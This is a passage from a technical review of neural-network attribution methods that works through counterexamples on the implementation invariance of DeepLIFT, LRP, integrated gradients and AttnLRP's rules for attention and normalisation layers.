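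Shrikumar and colleagues took the opposite view of LRP at the same conference in 2017. They treated its original rules as equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor, apart from the numerical stabilisers, and said that gradient × input does not solve saturation. Their account is the accurate one for ReLU networks when the bias is counted.

### The Sensitivity-n experiments

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods on trained networks, using a property that generalises completeness. An attribution satisfies **Sensitivity-n** if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output when one replaces those features with zero:

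$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{[S = 0]}) \qquad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n .$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference. When $n = 1$, it means that each attribution equals the effect of removing that feature alone. Occlusion-1 satisfies this case by construction, because it zeroes one feature at a time and records the change in output.

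No list of attributions can generally satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. For example, the minimum of two inputs at $(1, 1)$ falls by 1 when either input is set to zero, so Sensitivity-1 requires the attributions $(1, 1)$. It also falls by 1 when both are set to zero, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to sum to 1. Such a conflict requires an interaction between features, although Ancona and colleagues state that it arises in every nonlinear model. For the nonlinear function $x_1^2 + x_2$, the attributions $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ have the right total for every set of features, and both integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 produce them.

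Since exact agreement was out of reach, the experiments measured correlation. For a given input and a given $n$, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the actual changes in output. They averaged the result over a thousand inputs from each dataset and repeated it for values of $n$ from one feature to about 80% of them. The networks were ordinary ones for the time:

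| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Two dense layers of 512 units | ReLU 97.9%; tanh, sigmoid and softplus 98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer | ReLU 99.1%; tanh and softplus 98.8%; sigmoid 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Four convolutional layers and a dense layer, ReLU | 80.5% |
| 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
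| IMDB film reviews | One dense layer of 250 units, ReLU | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM, a recurrent network with multiplicative gates | 87.3% |

Occlusion-1 did best for very small sets, as expected, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better predicted the effect of removing many features together. An earlier test on a handwritten zero showed the same pattern. Removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

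DeepLIFT tracked integrated gradients closely on everything except the LSTM, whose gates multiply signals together. Some of this agreement is a mathematical necessity. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, a weighted sum in the first hidden layer moves at constant speed from $\bar z$ to $z$. The average of $f'$ along the line is therefore exactly the secant slope

$$\int_0^1 f'\big(\bar z + \alpha(z - \bar z)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}.$$

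If a network has one hidden layer and a linear output, each path from input to output contains only one activation, so Rescale and integrated gradients give the same attributions. The dense IMDB network has this form if one explains the score before any final sigmoid. In deeper networks, Rescale multiplies the average slopes of separate layers, while integrated gradients averages the products of the slopes, so the two methods can differ. The results for the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Inception networks are more informative because the methods could have disagreed on them.

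All the methods agreed on the dense IMDB network, with nearly perfect correlation for almost every set size. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network behaves almost linearly, so each word contributes regardless of its context. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods produced noisy maps and often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

Two features of the set-up limit what the correlations can establish. First, Pearson correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution leaves the score unchanged, although it would violate the equality that defines Sensitivity-n. Second, removing a pixel means setting it to zero, which is mid-grey in these MNIST images because the background is −1 and the stroke is 1. Empty background pixels therefore count as features that can be removed, which helps to explain why integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre of the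 handwritten zero. Shrikumar and colleagues used zero for the background, so their attributions measured the effect of a different change to the same digits.

ε-LRP matched gradient × input on the ReLU networks, as the proof requires, and failed on the networks with sigmoid and softplus activations, where its attributions piled up on a few features. Ancona and colleagues suspect the steep slopes near $z = 0$. For softplus at $z = 0.01$, the slope is about 70, although the function never rises faster than 1, so a single unit with a weighted sum near zero can dominate the whole map. The networks themselves were not at fault: with sigmoid or softplus activations they classified the digits about as accurately as with ReLU or tanh.

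## Why equivalent networks can receive different attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues trace implementation dependence to the backward pass, where LRP and DeepLIFT multiply discrete gradients through hidden quantities. Multiplying ordinary derivatives this way gives the same result as differentiating the whole function directly, but they write that "the chain rule does not hold for discrete gradients in general". They conclude that equivalent networks can get different attributions, which is right for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and for some versions of LRP. However, the inequality they print to support this conclusion is false, and the corrected argument covers fewer cases.

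### The inequality that cancels

Write $x$ for the input, $h$ for a hidden quantity, $y$ for the output and Δ for a change between reference and input. In these symbols the printed inequality is

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} \neq \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x}.$$

If all three quantities are single numbers, $\Delta h$ cancels and the two sides are equal. For example, let $h = x^2$ and $y = h^3$, and let $x$ go from 1 to 2. Then $h$ goes from 1 to 4 and $y$ from 1 to 64. The two slopes are 3 and 21, and their product is 63, which is also the direct slope. If $h$ has the same value at both ends, the right-hand side contains 0/0, but the two sides still agree in practice. The output doesn't change, so the direct slope is zero. The slope of $h$ is also zero, so the product is zero whatever number a program uses for 0/0.

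If there is only one input feature, equivalent networks give it the same Rescale attribution, even when one network has extra hidden units. Rescale contributions sum to the change in output, so a single feature receives the whole change.

Ancona and colleagues similarly say that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. The average depends on which variable moves evenly. In the example, the derivative $dy/dh = 3h^2$ has an average of 21 if $h$ moves evenly from 1 to 4, but 18.6 if $x$ moves evenly from 1 to 2, because more of the path then lies at small values of $h$. Multiplying by the average slope of $h$, which is 3, gives 63 in the first case and 55.8 in the second. Rescale takes a secant slope at each activation function, which is the first kind of average, so its chain rule is exact with one variable.

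### What composing discrete gradients guarantees

In *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics*, Matsubara, Ishikawa and Yaguchi (2019) introduce automatic discrete differentiation, which computes discrete gradients with a chain rule, as backpropagation does for ordinary gradients. The method lets them train a neural network to represent the energy of a physical system and then simulate the system without the energy drifting. The usual discrete gradients require either manual work on the energy formula or many evaluations. Automatic discrete differentiation uses the ordinary derivative for linear layers and the secant slope for activation functions, and takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary automatic differentiation. On a network of such layers, these derivatives and slopes are exactly DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale multipliers, although the paper does not cite DeepLIFT.

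They state their chain rule for functions of one variable, but the same reasoning works for whole layers. Suppose a layer turns the input $x$ into hidden values $h(x)$, and the rest of the network turns those into the output $f(h(x))$. Let $A$ be a matrix whose rows are discrete gradients of the hidden units, so that $A(x - x') = h(x) - h(x')$. Let $v$ be a discrete gradient of $f$ between $h(x')$ and $h(x)$. A backward pass computes $A^\top v$, and

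$$(A^\top v)\cdot(x - x') = v \cdot A(x - x') = v\cdot\big(h(x) - h(x')\big) = f(h(x)) - f(h(x')).$$

The result therefore accounts for the whole change in output. As the reference approaches the input, $A$ and $v$ approach ordinary derivatives, and $A^\top v$ approaches the gradient by the ordinary chain rule. So composing discrete gradients always gives a discrete gradient.

A function of several inputs, though, has many discrete gradients, and the proof does not determine which one a method produces. Two networks that compute the same function can produce different discrete gradients. Their difference must be perpendicular to $x - x'$, since both account for the same change in output. With one input, the only such vector is zero, so the discrete gradients are equal and the printed inequality fails.

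A simulation conserves energy with any of them, but an attribution consists of the individual components, and those are what can differ.

A correct version of the inequality has to apply one method for computing discrete gradients in two ways. The mean value discrete gradient, for example, is the average gradient along a straight line. It gives integrated gradients when applied to the whole network at once, and Rescale when applied to each layer separately and then composed, because an activation's average slope between two weighted sums is its secant slope. The two results agree if a straight line in the input stays straight, and is traversed at constant speed, in every hidden layer. A ReLU that switches on partway bends the line, but Rescale still uses a straight line between the endpoints at each layer.

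### One function, two networks

The example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to demonstrate the failure has two inputs and two layers of ReLUs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$
$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. Network $f$ does so in the outer unit, and $g$ does so before the first ReLU.

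The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. If $x_1 \geq 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the outer units receive the same sum. If $x_1 < 1$, the outer unit of $f$ receives a negative sum, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ is negative and subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ cannot raise it. The outer unit of $g$ receives $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is never positive. These two sums differ, but the outer ReLU maps both to zero.

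Take the input $(3, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues print only the final attributions, but the Rescale slopes behind them are easy to calculate:

| Network | Unit | Sum at reference → input | ReLU output at reference → input | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| $f$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
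| $f$ | outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1/2 |
| $g$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ | −1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 2/3 |
| $g$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | outer ReLU | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |

In $f$, the multipliers are $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot (-1) \cdot 1 = -\tfrac12$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the multipliers are $\tfrac23$ and −1, and the contributions are 2 and −1. Both pairs of contributions sum to 1, so the difference between the multipliers, $(\tfrac16, -\tfrac12)$, must be perpendicular to the change in input: $\tfrac16 \cdot 3 - \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0$.

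Integrated gradients follows the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The output is zero until $\alpha = \tfrac12$, where $3\alpha - 1 - \alpha = 0$, and after that the gradient is $(1, -1)$. The average gradient is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Rescale agrees with integrated gradients for $f$ because the network's first two ReLUs are active along the whole line, so their outputs change linearly. In $g$, the first ReLU stays at zero until $\alpha = \tfrac13$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is already rising. The outer sum therefore falls from 0 to $-\tfrac13$ and then climbs to 1, and it is negative for half of the line. Rescale uses only the sum's endpoint values, 0 and 1, so it gives the outer ReLU a slope of 1.

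One can also read the two results as different ways of dividing the threshold's effect between the inputs. In $f$, contributions of 3 and −1 reach the outer unit together, and the threshold reduces their total from 2 to 1, so Rescale halves both contributions. In $g$, the threshold reduces only $x_1$'s contribution, from 3 to 2, and $x_2$ then subtracts its full 1.

The attribution $(2, -1)$ comes from changing $x_1$ first, which raises the output to 2, and then $x_2$, which lowers it to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues define path methods as those that average gradients along a chosen path from reference to input. Every path method is implementation invariant because it uses only the function's gradients. Rescale on $f$ matches the straight path, and Rescale on $g$ matches the path that changes $x_1$ first. Each attribution would be legitimate under some path method, but here the path is determined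 by the placement of a bias, which the user may never have looked at.

### How far apart the answers can be

At $(3, 1)$ the disagreement is moderate. It gets worse if $x_2$ rises and the output approaches zero. The values below again use the Rescale rule with reference $(0, 0)$ and $x_1 = 3$:

| $x_2$ | Output | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 2, −1.5 |
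| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.27, −0.17 | 2, −1.9 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At $x_2 = 1.9$, the first feature receives more than seven times as much credit in $g$ as in $f$. As $x_2$ increases from 1.9 to 2.1, the attributions for $g$ drop from nearly $(2, -2)$ to zero, although the output barely changes. The outer ReLU of $g$ has its reference value at its corner, so its slope jumps from 1 to 0, as in the earlier example of the minimum of two inputs. The outer ReLU of $f$ has a reference value of −1, away from the corner, so the attributions for $f$ shrink smoothly.

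Not every pair of equivalent networks can disagree under Rescale. Leaving aside inputs and references that lie exactly on a border between linear regions, any one of the following conditions guarantees agreement:

- Only one feature differs from its reference value. Unchanged features get zero, so this feature must receive the whole change in output.
- No ReLU in either network switches on or off between the reference and the input. Every secant slope is then an ordinary derivative, and the chain rule for derivatives applies.
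- Both networks have a single hidden layer and a linear output. Rescale equals integrated gradients in such networks.
- Both networks use only ReLUs, have no biases, and have an all-zero reference. Rescale then equals gradient × input.

A counterexample therefore needs two changing features, at least one unit that switches, more than one nonlinear layer in at least one of the networks, and a bias or a non-zero reference. Most real image classifiers meet all these conditions, so the conditions rarely rule out the problem in practice. The smallest examples, such as a single ReLU, never show the problem because they don't meet all the conditions.

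Taking shorter steps makes the disagreement disappear. Sarpong and Commey list the convergence of Rescale to integrated gradients for small input increments among the known relations between attribution methods. For $f$ and $g$, three steps are enough. Apply Rescale to each third of the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, using the start of each step as the reference for that step:

| Step | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
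|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ to $(1, \tfrac13)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, \tfrac13)$ to $(2, \tfrac23)$ | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| $(2, \tfrac23)$ to $(3, 1)$ | 1 | −0.33 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both networks give these values. In the middle step, for example, the outer sum goes from $-\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac13$ in both, and the outer slope is $\tfrac12$. But each extra step needs another forward and backward pass. With many steps, Rescale is a version of integrated gradients and takes about as much computation.

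### What LRP gives depends on the bias

The 2017 paper prints a second set of results, for LRP: $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$, the same as for DeepLIFT. The caption does not name an LRP rule or explain how it treats the bias. Both matter:

| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ | Values printed by Sundararajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | the same |
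| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | the same |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | none |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | the same |
| LRP-0, bias counted | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | different |
| ε = 1, bias counted | 1.125, −0.25 | 1, −0.25 | none |
| γ = 1, bias counted | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 | none |
| z⁺ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | none |

The entries marked "none" or "different" come from working through each rule's formula by hand. (The αβ-rule with β above zero has no row. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ have no negative contributions, so the formula contains 0/0 and the result depends on how a program handles it.)

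The LRP-0 row determines whether the printed claim is correct. In $f$, the outer unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of −1. If the denominator includes the bias, it equals 1, and the inputs get 3 and −1. In $g$, the outer unit receives 2 and −1 with no bias, so the two hidden units have relevances of 2 and −1. The first hidden unit has a weighted sum of $3 - 1 = 2$, so its relevance of 2 becomes $\tfrac32 \cdot 2 = 3$ at $x_1$. The two networks give the same attributions, as will any two equivalent ReLU networks away from the corners, because this version of LRP-0 equals gradient × input.

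Leaving out the bias changes the denominator in $f$ from 1 to 2, which gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the first hidden unit now passes its entire relevance of 2 to $x_1$, giving 2 and −1. Both pairs match the printed values, so the LRP counterexample is correct for LRP-0 only when the denominator omits the bias.

In a ReLU network with biases, neither version of LRP-0 has both conservation and implementation invariance. If the bias is counted, the features' relevances sum to 2, although the output is 1. If it is left out, they sum to 1 but depend on how the network is built. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) mentions both conservation and, for γ = 0, agreement with gradient × input, but in such a network these properties belong to different versions of the rule.

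Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had made the same claim a year earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), using a pair of equivalent networks at the input $(1, 1)$. They described LRP as both relying on the local gradient at each activation function and distributing the prediction score exactly among the features. A method that used ordinary gradients at the activations and ordinary weights everywhere else would be gradient × input, so it would give equivalent networks the same attributions. The exact distribution suggests a version of LRP without the bias, which can give them different attributions. Later papers have repeated the conclusion without limiting it to that version. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), for instance, cites the 2017 paper among its evidence that LRP violates implementation invariance when applying its rules to ReLU layers.

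Counting the bias does not rescue LRP-0 outside ReLU networks. The sigmoid and tanh are shifted and scaled copies of each other:

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(z/2).$$

We can therefore build $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with either activation function. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 0.88. In the sigmoid network, LRP-0 assigns 0.44 to each feature. In the tanh network, the constant $\tfrac12$ is a bias of the output unit and receives 0.5 of the 0.88, so each feature gets 0.19. Rescale with an all-zero reference gives each feature 0.19 in both networks, because subtracting the reference output cancels the constant.

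Another weakness of the ε-rule is that the scale of each unit affects the explanation unless ε is negligible. With ε = 1, a unit with a weighted sum of 3 passes on three quarters of the gradient. The rescaling from the first section, which tripled a unit's incoming weights and cut its outgoing weight to a third, raises this share to nine tenths.

### A failure without biases or activation functions

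The z⁺-rule gives $(1, 0)$ for both $f$ and $g$, so this pair doesn't show that the rule depends on implementation. ($(1, 0)$ is still not a good explanation, because raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but $x_2$ receives zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use network $f$ to make the same criticism of guided backpropagation and of deconvolution, an older method that also drops negative signals.) A simpler function shows that the z⁺-rule is not invariant either.

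Take $y = x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$. A network that copies $x_1$ to the output gives it a relevance of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Another network can compute the same output as

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - x_2,$$

with one linear hidden unit for the sum and another for $x_2$. The hidden units have the values 2 and 1, and they contribute 2 and −1 to the output. The z⁺-rule gives the whole relevance of 1 to the first unit because the second contributes negatively. The first unit has two equal contributions and passes 0.5 to each input. The attribution is $(0.5, 0.5)$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output at all. This also violates Sensitivity(b), the requirement that such a feature get zero.

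LRP-0 handles the case correctly. It gives the hidden units relevances of 2 and −1, so $x_2$ receives 1 through the first and −1 through the second. These cancel, leaving attributions of $(1, 0)$. Rescale gives the same result. The γ-rule gives an intermediate result, which is $(0.67, 0.33)$ for γ = 1.

The attributions differ because the z⁺-rule treats positive and negative contributions differently. The network has no biases, and no activation functions whose slopes a finite step could change. If a network adds a quantity and later subtracts it, the backward pass must subtract it too, which the z⁺-rule can't do. Writing the function as $(x_1 + c\,x_2) - c\,x_2$ with a positive constant $c$ gives $x_1$ a relevance of $1/(1 + c)$, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. With $c = 9$, $x_1$ gets only 0.1 although it alone determines the output, and the irrelevant $x_2$ gets 0.9.

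*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) does this to a real image classifier, VGG19. Its test divides the input into a grid of cells and gives each cell its own classification head (the final layers, which produce the class scores). Each head is connected only to its own cell's features, so attributing its output to any other cell must be wrong. The paper then inserts a linear layer between the features and the head without changing any output. After this change, the z⁺-rule assigns nearly all attribution to the disconnected cells.

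Someone designed that layer to make the rule give misleading attributions, and ordinary training would not be expected to produce it in such an extreme form. But adding the layer requires no special access to the backward pass and does not change the outputs, so comparing the two networks' predictions on any number of images would not reveal which one has the misleading heatmaps.

### RevealCancel and the minimum of three inputs

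RevealCancel gives $f$ and $g$ the same attributions because each inner ReLU carries only one feature and the outer ReLU receives one positive and one negative term. The rule's positive and negative groups therefore contain one feature each, and averaging over their two possible orders gives the Shapley values, which depend only on the network's outputs. The caption of the 2017 example cites the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, which had no RevealCancel rule, so the published result does not apply to RevealCancel.

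RevealCancel's two groups are not enough for three features. Shrikumar and colleagues build the minimum of two inputs as $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. For positive inputs and an all-zero reference, RevealCancel gives each input half of the result. Nesting this network gives the minimum of three inputs, either as $\min(\min(a, b), c)$ or as $\min(a, \min(b, c))$.

At $(3, 2, 1)$ the output is 1. In the first arrangement, the outer comparison gives 0.5 to $c$ and 0.5 to the inner minimum, which divides its share equally between $a$ and $b$. In the second arrangement, $a$ gets 0.5, and $b$ and $c$ split the other 0.5 equally. The attributions are therefore $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$ in the first arrangement and $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ in the second.

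This calculation assumes that the inner minimum is a separate unit. But the inner minimum is a linear combination of $a$ (or $b$) and a ReLU, so those terms could instead feed directly into the outer unit, which would change the groups. In the first arrangement, the outer ReLU would then receive 3 from $a$, −1 from the first ReLU and −1 from $c$, instead of 2 from the inner minimum and −1 from $c$. The groups would be 3 and −2 instead of 2 and −1.

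Applying the formulas to the new groups gives a multiplier of $\tfrac23$ for the positive group and $\tfrac12$ for the negative one. The direct part of $a$'s contribution is $3 \cdot (1 - \tfrac23) = 1$, and the first ReLU has a multiplier of $-1 + \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$. That ReLU's change of 1 consists of 2 from $a$ and −1 from $b$, so $a$ loses 1 and $b$ gains 0.5. Finally, $c$ gets 0.5. The same procedure for the other arrangement completes the table:

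| Method and network | $a = 3$ | $b = 2$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevealCancel, $\min(\min(a,b),c)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| RevealCancel, same network with linear steps merged | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RevealCancel, $\min(a,\min(b,c))$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RevealCancel, same network with linear steps merged | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Rescale, all four networks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

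These values are calculated directly from the published formulas, and every row sums to 1. Rescale gives the same attributions for every network here because the networks have no biases and the reference is zero, which makes it equal to gradient × input. RevealCancel gives four different sets of attributions for the same function.

Merging the linear steps leaves every ReLU unchanged, but in the last RevealCancel row it gives $b$ a negative attribution. Raising an input never lowers a minimum, so no path from the reference along which the inputs only rise can produce a negative attribution. By contrast, each of the two Rescale results on $f$ and $g$ corresponded to such a path.

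## Rules for products, attention and normalisation

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule works on units with one input, because a secant slope is one change divided by another. Language models contain many units with several inputs. Their attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other, and their normalisation layers divide every number in a list by a measure of the list's overall size. Suppose two factors change from reference values $a'$ and $b'$ to $a$ and $b$. Their product changes by

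$$ab - a'b' = b'\,\Delta a + a'\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b .$$

The first two terms are the effects of changing $a$ alone and $b$ alone, respectively. The last term arises only when both change, and the function does not determine how to divide it between them. With a reference of zero, the first two terms vanish and the last term is the entire product.

### Products of two and three factors

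The path-by-path formula of Ancona and colleagues replaces only the slopes of activation functions, so it excludes units that multiply signals. To show what goes wrong, they give the function

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

and state, without working through the numbers, that DeepLIFT violates completeness on it. Take the input $(2, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$. The first ReLU rises from 0 to 1 while its weighted sum goes from −1 to 1, so its Rescale slope is ½. The second ReLU has a slope of 1. The product rises from 0 to 1.

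If a program uses the ordinary gradient at the product, the derivative for each factor is the value of the other factor, here 1. The contributions are $2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$ for $x_2$. They add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1, because the gradient counts the joint term once for each factor.

Averaging each factor over its two endpoints removes the double counting:

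$$m_a = \frac{b' + b}{2}, \qquad m_b = \frac{a' + a}{2}.$$

Each factor now gets its own effect plus half of the joint term. For a single product, this rule is the mean value discrete gradient. In the example, both multipliers are ½, so each feature contributes ½ and the contributions sum to the correct total. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, because the first ReLU stays off for half of the straight-line path.

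With three factors, the equal split makes the result depend on how a program groups the multiplications. The function $x \cdot x \cdot y$, with a reference of zero, is enough to show it:

| Computation | Share of $x$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(x \cdot x) \cdot y$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x \cdot (x \cdot y)$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| One product of three factors, a third each | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients, for any grouping | 2/3 | 1/3 |

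In the first row, the outer product gives half to $y$ and half to $x \cdot x$, and $x$ receives all of the second half. In the second row, $x$ gets half directly and then half of the remainder. The example contains no bias, activation function or corner. Gradient × input gives the same attributions for every grouping, but they add up to three times the output. The trade-off resembles the one for LRP-0 in ReLU networks with biases, where neither treatment of the bias gave both conservation and invariance.

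Current language models such as Qwen2 contain a similar function, a gate that computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) \cdot v$, where $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums and $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u \cdot \sigma(u)$, with $\sigma$ the sigmoid. If the program treats SiLU as one function, the equal split gives half of the relevance to $u$ and half to $v$. If it multiplies $u$, $\sigma(u)$ and $v$ in one step, $u$ gets two thirds. If it computes $u \cdot (\sigma(u) \cdot v)$, $u$ gets three quarters.

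### Attention under AttnLRP

An attention layer computes three vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text: a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. With the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key,

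$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV .$$

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives LRP rules for each of these steps. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and these have scalar values 5 and −5. The output is then $4 - 1 = 3$. Suppose the output's relevance is also 3.

**Matrix products.** The ε-rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, which get 4 and −1. Each term is a product, and AttnLRP's uniform rule gives each of $N$ factors a share of $1/N$. The two weights therefore get 2 and −0.5, and the two values get the same. For a weight $A_{ji}$ in a full matrix product, the two steps combine into

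$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}.$$

Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers applied the ε-rule to both factors without halving. The weights would then get 4 and −1, the values would also get 4 and −1, and the total would be 6 instead of 3.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the uniform rule from a Taylor expansion and also from Shapley values with a zero baseline. Their Shapley calculation treats the factors as players, so the result can differ from the Shapley values of the features when one feature enters through several factors. For $x \cdot x \cdot y$, the Shapley values of the features $x$ and $y$ are half the product each, however a program groups the factors. Repeated features are normal in attention because a token's query, key and value all come from the same vector. The order of multiplication can matter too. Some efficient transformers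 leave out the softmax, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. If each matrix is a single number, the equal split gives the query, key and value shares of ¼, ¼ and ½ in the first order and ½, ¼ and ¼ in the second.

**The softmax.** Let $x_i$ be the scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights, and $R(s_i)$ the relevance of each weight. The rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

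A softmax turns scores of 1.386 and 0 into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the weights have relevances of 2 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5, the first score receives $1.386 \cdot (2 - 0.8 \cdot 1.5) = 1.109$. The second receives nothing because it is zero. The remaining 0.391 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ for each, as if the function had a bias.

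This rule is gradient × input for the softmax, written in terms of relevance, and it also fails under saturation. If a weight is close to 1 and holds all the relevance, the expression in brackets is close to zero and the constant term absorbs nearly all of that relevance. In an attention layer, half of the relevance still passes through the values. A softmax at the end of a classifier has no such value path, so Achtibat and colleagues remove it and explain the class scores.

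Earlier work tried three other treatments. One passes each weight's relevance unchanged to its score, and another spreads the constant term evenly over the scores. Both conserve relevance but can assign some of it to a score of exactly zero, which the next step down then divides by. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, these treatments produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

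The third treatment, CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022), holds the attention weights constant, so in the example the values receive relevance scores of 4 and −1 and the weights receive none. This is stable and conserves relevance, but the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends, never receive any.

### Normalisation layers

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides each number by the root mean square of all $N$ numbers:

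$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1N \textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

It then multiplies the result by a learned scale. LayerNorm, an older variant, subtracts the mean first. At the input $(3, 4)$, $g$ is 3.54 and the first output is 0.85. Here are four ways to divide that output between the two inputs, calculated by hand with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and no learned scale:

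| Treatment | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_2 = 4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.00 |
| Hold $g$ constant (AttnLRP, CP-LRP) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Treat the layer as the product $x_1 \cdot (1/g)$ and split equally | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ | 5.12 | −4.27 | 0.85 |

Gradient × input fails for LayerNorm because doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged. The inputs' attributions therefore nearly cancel, and practically all the relevance goes to a constant term. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the inputs would together receive only about one millionth of the relevance.

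AttnLRP avoids the problem by holding $g$ constant, as CP-LRP did before it. Each output's relevance then goes entirely to the input in the same position. In the example, $x_2$ gets none of the first output's relevance, although setting $x_2$ to zero would raise that output from 0.85 to 1.41.

The third row applies AttnLRP's own rules for products and for functions of one input to the elementary steps of the calculation instead of to the whole layer. This gives $x_2$ positive credit for an output that $x_2$ lowers. The attributions therefore depend on whether the software treats the steps as a normalisation layer. Integrated gradients doesn't have this dependence, but a zero reference works badly for it here because the layer is extremely steep near zero, and the two attributions grow without limit as ε shrinks.

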